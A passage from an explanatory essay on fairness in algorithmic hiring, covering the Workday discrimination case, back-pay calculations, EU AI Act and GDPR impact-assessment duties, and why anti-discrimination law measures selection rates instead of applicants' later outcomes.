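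Lin reasoned earlier that a tool's overall effect can be tested even if the effect varies between employers, which helps applicants to sue together. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### The harm applicants must show

Under the 2025 order, applicants can sue to stop a discriminatory practice if they show that it denied them the chance to compete on equal terms and that they intend to apply through Workday again. They don't have to show that they were qualified or would probably have got the job. Someone who found a better job the next day could meet this test as easily as someone who spent a year out of work.

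Money is different. Lin noted that an applicant's qualifications could affect any claim for damages, which the court might have to consider person by person. When a US court awards back pay for a discriminatory refusal to hire, it generally starts from

Back pay = what the person would have earned in the job − what they earned instead

This is the difference between two potential outcomes, which is the central quantity in impact fairness. If JS would have earned $30,000 in a job but instead earned $22,000 elsewhere, her loss is $8,000. If she had found no work despite a reasonable search, her loss would be $30,000.

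The law sometimes counts the later consequences of a rejection, but only after someone has established discrimination, and it does so to compensate individuals rather than to compare groups. Suppose a policy selected women and men at equal rates, but the rejected women had much more to lose than the rejected men. The equal selection rates would leave the women without a disparate impact claim, so their greater losses would not be counted.

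### Europe's impact assessments

The European Union's AI Act treats software for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk, partly because it can affect people's career prospects and livelihoods. Most of the resulting duties concern the system and how people run it. Suppliers must manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and check their data for bias. Employers must provide human oversight, monitor the system, tell applicants that they are using it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. None of these duties requires anyone to find out what later happened to rejected applicants.

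The Act's fundamental rights impact assessment comes closer to impact fairness. Before using a high-risk system, certain organisations must identify the groups of people it is likely to affect and the specific harms they may suffer, and say what they will do if those harms occur. They must also state how long and how often they intend to use the system.

This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of certain systems for credit scoring and for life and health insurance, so most private employers are exempt. A city council would have to assess software that filters its job applicants, but the restaurants and hotels where JS applies would not. A private bank would have to assess the system that scores its borrowers, but not the one that screens its job applicants.

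Organisations that have to carry out the assessment must describe possible harms, but they don't have to estimate how much a rejection reduces anyone's employment or pay, compare the system with an alternative, or check their forecast against later records. A council could write that its software might unfairly exclude older applicants without learning how many it excluded or what happened to them afterwards.

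The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires private employers to assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms before processing personal data in ways likely to create a high risk, which can include automated screening. This assessment can cover discrimination and lost opportunities, but it is a judgement made in advance, and the employer does not normally have to publish it.

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to recruitment systems from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). So as of late 2026, no completed assessments under these rules exist to show whether the duties change anything.

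### Why lawmakers use selection rates

Selection rates suit a legal test because an employer can calculate them from its own records on the day it makes its decisions, and an auditor can repeat the calculation. Later outcomes may take years to appear, but an applicant usually has only 180 or 300 days to file a federal discrimination complaint with the EEOC.

Comparing selection rates also requires much less data than comparing later effects. By the sample-size formula for trials, about 390 applicants in each group are enough to detect a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%, an impact ratio of 0.8. Detecting a one-point difference between a decision's effects on women's and men's later employment takes about 308,000 people. Few employers could collect that much data, and if a court required it, most applicants would have no remedy.

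Employers are also more clearly responsible for whom they interview than for what happens to rejected applicants over the next year, which depends on other employers, the local economy and family circumstances. If two firms reject similar people and the largest factory in one firm's town has just closed, that firm's rejections will do more harm, but it would be odd to call it more discriminatory. An unfair test can also wrong a worker whether or not it affects their later life, and the court in Mobley's case treats the harm this way.

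A badly designed outcome test could make matters worse. If regulators checked only how long the people selected stayed in work, they would reward employers for behaving like the imaginary system Alpha, which selected women who had good prospects anyway. To avoid this, regulators would need an estimate of how those people would have fared if they had not been selected, which experts could dispute for years.

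Some rejected applicants would also reasonably object if the employer passed on their details so that others could track their pay, benefits or health.

However, selection rates are more complicated and easier to dispute than they first appear. The Workday case shows that lawyers can argue over what counts as selection and who must hand over the records. Employers can also improve their impact ratio without improving anyone's prospects. For example, a firm could interview 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, then hire eight of the men and two of the women. Its screening software would have a perfect impact ratio, but 38 of the 40 women interviewed would have gained only an extra interview.

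Courts could keep using selection rates to judge individual employers, while researchers studied later outcomes across many employers to find which tools and rejections do the most damage. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers make algorithmic hiring more transparent and create new ways for independent researchers to study it. Their work was possible only because pymetrics agreed to share its records. For research on later outcomes, vendors would also have to keep applicants' scores for much longer than the six months the EU requires for logs, since the effect of narrowly failing the US census test was still visible after 13 years.
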